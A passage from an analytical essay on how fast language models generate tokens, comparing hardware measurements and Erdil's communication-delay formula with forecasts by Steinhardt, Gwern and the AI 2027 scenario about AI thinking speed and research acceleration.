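The measured speeds and prices give some evidence about α. At six times the standard price, fast mode is worth buying for customers whose α is above about 2, and at twice the price for those above about 0.8. If the typical customer had an α of 3 or 4, almost everyone would use it, but Anthropic recommends standard speed for long autonomous tasks. Similarly, in early 2026 a typical provider served DeepSeek-R1 at about 35 tokens per second, far below the 116 in Erdil's efficient setup. Customers seem to vary too much for a single α to describe them, and many care less about speed than Erdil assumed.

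### Chips built for speed

The fastest services use different hardware. OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced a limited preview of GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second, up to 14 times its standard speed, but gave no price. The preview runs on Cerebras chips, each the size of a whole silicon wafer. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip has 44 gigabytes of fast memory and reads 21,000 terabytes per second, over 6,000 times as much as an H100. Signals between its 900,000 cores also stay on the same piece of silicon. Techzine's *OpenAI swaps Nvidia for Cerebras with GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark* reported that this smaller OpenAI model had already passed 1,000 tokens per second on Cerebras hardware in February.

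Nvidia now sells a system with Groq's technology, the Groq 3 LPX, which connects 256 chips. Nvidia reports that Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 tokens per second on it with Gemma 4 31B, a dense model from Google, at a context length of 100,000 tokens. The speed was almost the same at 10,000 tokens. The KV cache slows this system far less than it slows ordinary chips, because each chip reads 150 terabytes per second and all 256 can read at once.

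NVIDIA attributes this speed to shorter delays between chips, which fits Erdil's theory. On most systems a chip must request a transfer, wait for confirmation and compete with other traffic. On the Groq system, software plans every transfer in advance, down to the clock cycle, so a chip can send each small piece of a result as soon as it is ready.

By a rough calculation using the square-root rule, a dense model with 31 billion parameters should reach about 350 tokens per second on H100s. The Groq chips have 45 times the bandwidth, which raises the predicted speed by a factor of 3.6, to about 1,250 tokens per second. To reach 3,431, the delay per hop would have to fall to about a fifth of the microsecond Erdil assumed, or by less if the system also used speculative decoding. The result is therefore compatible with the formula, but only with very different inputs, so Erdil's figures for the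 H100 are not limits on AI hardware in general.

### How much faster could models get?

The essayist Gwern makes the stronger claim in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025) that LLMs are still far from the physical limits on generating text. Gwern starts from a Cerebras system that ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens per second and finished a programming task in about 1.5 seconds. Gwern lists ten ways to cut that time and would not be surprised if together they brought it down to about 10 milliseconds, which would be 150 times faster.

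Some of the ten would speed up the hardware through higher clock speeds and better cooling, chips with one model's parameters built into the circuits, or computing with light. Others would reduce the work, for example through programming languages that use fewer tokens, shorter reasoning, smaller models, or merging several thin layers into a wide one. Erdil's theory doesn't rule any of this out, because it takes the model and the chips as given. It even supports merging layers, since depth slows a model down more than width does.

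The 2026 results support Gwern on the direction of change. Software alone almost doubled the best speed on Nvidia's chips for one large model, and specialised hardware brought a leading model to 750 tokens per second. The results support a factor of 150 much less. The Groq system is 2.3 times as fast as Gwern's Cerebras example, but it runs a model less than half the size, and by the square-root rule size alone accounts for a factor of 1.5.

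Gwern's ten methods also overlap, so their gains won't simply multiply, and several could make the model worse. Gwern imagines a model "halved repeatedly a dozen times", which would shrink a 70-billion-parameter model to about 17 million parameters. It would run 64 times as fast under the square-root rule, but Gwern gives no evidence that a model so small could still write the program.

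## How much faster than people could AI think, and would that speed up AI progress?

Some claims about how AI compares with people and how fast AI progress might become depend on how quickly a model can produce tokens. Erdil's formula offers a way to check these claims, which come from other writers. Erdil's paper doesn't discuss either topic.

### 125 times human speed

Steinhardt's 2023 forecast of language models in 2030 assumes that people think at about 380 words, or roughly 500 tokens, per minute. GPT-4 ran at almost exactly that speed in April 2023. Steinhardt's median estimate was that models would run at five times human speed (with a range of 0.5 to 20), because going faster would bring users little practical benefit. But under the k² rule, a company that paid five times as much could run the model another 25 times faster, or 125 times as fast as a person.

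Steinhardt also estimated that the company that trained such a model would have enough compute for 1.8 million years of human-equivalent work. At five times human speed, 1.8 million copies would finish it in 2.4 months. At 125 times human speed, the company could run only a fifth as many copies, but each would do a year's work in three days.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind the AI 2027 scenario, thought the faster option would be hugely important if it was real. In a comment on Erdil's post *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, he argued that an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, would depend most on tasks that require long chains of thought, and that AI would do those tasks over a hundred times faster than people. He asked others to check the claim.

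Steinhardt's estimate of the price of faster thinking, at least, looks wrong for Nvidia's chips. Steinhardt expected a 25-fold gain in speed to cost five times as much per token, but in SemiAnalysis measurements on chips newer than the H100, a tenfold gain cost 30 times as much. A speed of 125 times Steinhardt's human benchmark is about 1,050 tokens per second, while Erdil's full model gives a maximum of 215 for any of the large models on H100s.

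### Clock speed and thinking speed

Erdil wrote the post in January 2024 to counter a simpler argument that AI would think millions of times faster than humans. The argument rests on comparing a GPU's clock, which ticks about a billion times per second, with synapses in the brain, which fire 1 to 100 times per second. Erdil attributes a version of it to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky.

On an A100 chip, even the smallest matrix multiplication takes about 4.5 microseconds, or over 6,000 clock ticks, and one that uses the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds. A model with 100 layers and two of these efficient multiplications in sequence per layer therefore needs about 20 milliseconds per token, or 50 tokens per second.

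That figure is a limit only on efficient service. At 4.5 microseconds each, the same 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, and several services now run far above 50 tokens per second. But the figure still describes standard service well. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) put the leading models at about 30 to 60 tokens per second in May 2026.

Erdil proposed comparing total computation instead. By the estimate he used, a brain performs about 10^15 operations per second, as many as an H100. A language model of the time needed 10^11 to 10^12 operations per token, so a computer with a brain's capacity could generate 1,000 to 10,000 tokens per second. Erdil concluded that there was "no meaningful sense" in which the models of 2024 thought faster than people.

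In reply to Erdil, one commenter pointed out that 50 tokens per second comes to about 18,000 lines of code per hour, perhaps 100 times what a programmer writes. Another estimated that models were already 10 to 100 times faster than people at tasks both could do. Erdil answered that this ignores quality, and that by the same reasoning a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4. The commenter suggested comparing speeds on the hardest tasks that both can do. For research, this is a better measure than total computation, but it only applies once AI can do the research.

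Other commenters argued that future hardware could be much faster. One, an AI chip engineer, calculated that giving each parameter of a 175-billion-parameter model its own multiplier would take about 310,000 times as many multipliers as an H100 has. Such a machine might run a million times faster than a brain. Erdil replied that a single chip with 10^15 multipliers would be over a kilometre across, so the speed of light would limit its clock to about 300,000 ticks per second. The engineer proposed splitting it into thousands of chips with optical links. That would allow faster clocks, but sending results between chips at every layer would still cause a delay, which is the subject of Erdil's later paper.

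Another objection to Erdil's emphasis on total computation is that faster thinking speeds up history in a simple way that more computation doesn't. If AI researchers thought 10 to 100 times as fast as people, decades of research could fit into a year.

### A million copies at 50 times human speed

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes how AI could become superintelligent by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, one of the scenario's supporting documents, Dean (2025) expects a leading company to be able to run about a million copies of an AI researcher at 50 times human speed by the end of 2027, using 6% of its computing power. Dean equates that speed with 500 words per second, which implies a human benchmark of 10 words per second.

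The detailed figures are lower than the headline. For the last quarter of 2027, Dean's table lists 600,000 copies running at 430 tokens per second, which is about 320 words per second, or 32 times human speed.

Dean derives the tradeoff between the number of copies and their speed from a hypothetical 2027 chip with about 200 times the memory bandwidth of an H100. The calculation uses 1,000 of these chips, though the company would have about 4,000 for its AI researchers in early 2027 and 10,000 by the end of the year. The model has 10 trillion parameters and 250 layers. At one extreme, each chip runs its own instance of the model and serves 440 copies at once. At the other, each group of ten chips shares an instance and serves only ten copies.

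| Chips per instance | Copies | Tokens/s per copy | Total tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 440,000 | 45 | 19.8 million |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1,350 | 1.35 million |

The second row assumes that communication between the ten chips causes no bottleneck. Erdil's simple formula gives a much lower speed. With 250 layers, four all-reduces per layer and 1 microsecond per hop, communication adds 250 × 4 × 2(√10 − 1) microseconds per token, or about 4.3 milliseconds. At the row's 1,350 tokens per second, each token takes only 0.74 milliseconds. Adding the two gives about 5.1 milliseconds, so the model would run at about 200 tokens per second, or 15 times Dean's human benchmark instead of 100 times. By the formula, the model would run fastest on four chips, at about 260 tokens per second.

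Neither Erdil nor Dean made this calculation. It is rough because the chip is hypothetical and the formula was designed for larger groups of chips. But Epoch AI found a similar delay when it fitted its own inference model to 111 benchmark runs on Nvidia chips. That delay was fixed at about 5 milliseconds per step and covers communication and other overheads.

Faster communication would close part of the gap. Dean's model would reach about 320 tokens per second if each all-reduce took 2.4 microseconds, as in the method that Taneja and colleagues tested on eight chips. It would reach about 450 if each took 1.5 microseconds, as Davies and colleagues assumed.

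Changing the model would help more. Running attention and the feedforward block in parallel halves the number of all-reduces, and using 125 wider layers instead of 250 halves it again. Even at 1 microsecond per hop, these two changes would bring the speed to about 550 tokens per second. Epoch AI estimates that the best speculative decoding triples the output at a given batch size. If it did the same here, the model would reach about 1,650 tokens per second, above Dean's figure. A company could therefore build a model this fast, but it would have to design it for speed from the start.

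Communication bottlenecks change the tradeoff at the fast extreme, though Dean was fairly confident that they would not change it much. They affect Dean's average speeds less, because those start at 230 tokens per second for the 10-trillion-parameter model and reach 430 only after the model has shrunk to 2 trillion parameters.

### What counts as human speed?

By Dean's benchmark, AI passed 50 times human speed in 2026. OpenAI announced a speed of 750 tokens per second for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is about 560 words per second, or 56 times the rate Dean assumes for a person. That multiple depends heavily on the assumed human rate, as other measures of human speed show. The first column of multiples is for a typical service at 35 tokens per second.

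| Human activity | Words per second | AI at 35 tokens/s | AI at 750 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typing quickly | 1 | 26 times as fast | 560 times |
| Reading | 5 | 5 times | 110 times |
| Thinking, Steinhardt's figure | 6.3 | 4 times | 89 times |
| Thinking, Dean's figure | 10 | 2.6 times | 56 times |
| Thinking, expanded into full sentences | 70 | 0.4 times | 8 times |

Steinhardt considered two figures for the speed of human thought, both from the same research on inner speech. People seem to think in fragments at about 380 words per minute, which would become about 4,200 words per minute if everything the fragments mean were written out. Steinhardt chose the lower figure partly because it is close to how fast people read and listen.

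Even a perfect count of words would not measure thinking, because a model may need more words than a person to solve the same problem. Suppose a problem takes a person ten minutes and a model 20,000 tokens of reasoning. At 35 tokens per second, the model takes nine and a half minutes, barely faster than the person. At 750 tokens per second, it takes 27 seconds, which makes it 22 times as fast as the person, compared with 56 or 89 times in the table. Code is an example in the other direction, since people write it much more slowly than they think.

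Besides generating tokens, an agent spends time waiting for programs to run, web pages to load and experiments to finish. Faster chips for the model don't shorten these waits.

Gwern notes in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* that a fast, simple system can beat a slower, smarter one in direct competition, as in high-frequency trading, where being first by a nanosecond can win most of the trades. Research rarely rewards raw speed in this way.

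### How much would faster thinking speed up research?

Amdahl's law, which engineers use to estimate the gain from speeding up part of a process, applies here. If thinking takes up a share f of research time and AI does it s times faster, the whole process speeds up by:

1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

The table compares the 50-fold speed of the AI 2027 headline with the 15-fold speed that communication delays would allow at Dean's fast extreme.

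| Share of research time spent thinking | Overall gain at 15 times | Overall gain at 50 times |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 90% | 6.3 | 8.5 |
| 99% | 13 | 34 |

If thinking takes up half of research time, making it 50 times faster would nearly double the pace of research, and even infinitely fast thinking could only double it. In that case, communication delays between chips would make almost no difference to takeoff. They matter much more in fields such as mathematics, where nearly all the work is thinking.

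A commenter on Erdil's post gave the example of engine design. An AI could do ten years of design work in a day and produce 1,000 candidate engines. Manufacturing them all in parallel would take a month, and accelerated wear tests would take another. Ten rounds would take 20 months, compared with 100 years for human engineers, which is about 60 times faster. A designer who thought a million times faster would barely shorten the 20 months.

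Another commenter replied that fast thinkers would avoid slow steps altogether. They could spend the equivalent of centuries improving simulations, choose each experiment carefully and work first on technologies that are quick to test. This is a fair criticism of Amdahl's law, which treats the share of time spent on experiments as fixed. The strength of the criticism depends on how much a simulation can reveal without new data, which the two commenters never agreed on. Kokotajlo accepted that the slowest step would limit progress but still expected AI research to become more than ten times faster.

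Experiments that need many chips are often the slow step in AI research. Dean expects the leading company to raise the share of its computing power used for experiments from 4% in 2024 to 35% in late 2027. In this forecast, the company uses only 6% to run the AI researchers themselves, because if it ran more of them, they would have too few chips for their experiments.

Faster thinking also accounts for little of the speedup in AI progress that AI 2027 forecasts. During 2027, the number of AI copies doubles and their speed rises from 230 to 430 tokens per second, while the pace of AI progress goes from 4 times the normal rate to 2,000 times. Almost all of that increase has to come from the models becoming better researchers, because running twice as many copies at nearly twice the speed would not be enough.

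### A few fast copies or many slow ones

A company with a fixed number of chips has to choose between running many copies of an AI slowly and a few copies fast. If research consisted of independent tasks, the company should always run many slow copies, because that produces the most total output. But some research has to happen in order. A mathematician can't use a lemma before someone has proved it, and 1,000 researchers who start at the same time will duplicate some of each other's work.

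Economists often model this by assuming that research output grows with the number of researchers to the power λ, where λ is less than 1. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to double the output. Speeding up every researcher speeds up the whole project by the same factor, as long as nothing else holds it back. A company should then prefer fewer, faster copies if the factor by which speed increases is greater than the factor by which the number of copies falls, raised to the power λ.

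| Comparison | Gain in speed | Reduction in copies | Fast copies are better if λ is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dean's two extremes | 30-fold | 440-fold | 0.6 |
| The same, with Erdil's communication delays | 4.4-fold | 440-fold | 0.2 |
| Nvidia chips in SemiAnalysis' measurements | 10-fold | 300-fold | 0.4 |

In the SemiAnalysis measurements, each chip's total output fell to about 1/30 of what it had been. Each copy also used ten times as many tokens, so the chip could run only about 1/300 as many copies.

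Communication delays therefore matter for the choice between fast and slow copies, even if they hardly change the result of Amdahl's law. Without delays, moderate duplication of effort is enough to make 1,000 fast copies more productive than 440,000 slow ones, but with Erdil's delays the duplication would have to be extreme. Copies of a single model probably think more alike than human colleagues do, which would lower λ and favour speed. Dean expects companies to shift somewhat towards fast copies in 2028, as adding more copies brings less and less benefit.

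In practice a company would mix fast and efficient copies, perhaps running most at an efficient speed and reserving the fast ones for steps that hold up other work.

A shortage of chips would make fast copies more expensive. Epoch AI estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold per year, while the world's capacity to produce them at a fixed model size grows only 3.4-fold, so it expects the price of tokens from large models to rise. In its idealised calculation for a rack of 72 Nvidia chips, total output keeps growing until about 870 users share the rack. A company that gives the rack to a handful of fast researchers loses most of that output, which it could have sold.

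Agents make the shortage worse because they work with long contexts. Epoch AI estimates that the Nvidia Blackwell chips sold by the end of 2025 could together produce 20 billion tokens per second with 8,000-token prompts, but only 500 million with 128,000-token prompts.

### Forecasts in late 2026

Erdil and Kokotajlo debated the future of AI on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026. As Patel reports, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that before 2029 an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo puts it above 50% and expects superintelligence in 2027. They agreed that these probabilities are not very far apart and that society needs a plan in either case.

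Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which is earlier than he previously expected. In a 2025 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he and Tamay Besiroglu, a fellow Mechanize founder, discussed why human-level AI might take another three decades. Erdil expects AI in 2027 to be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.
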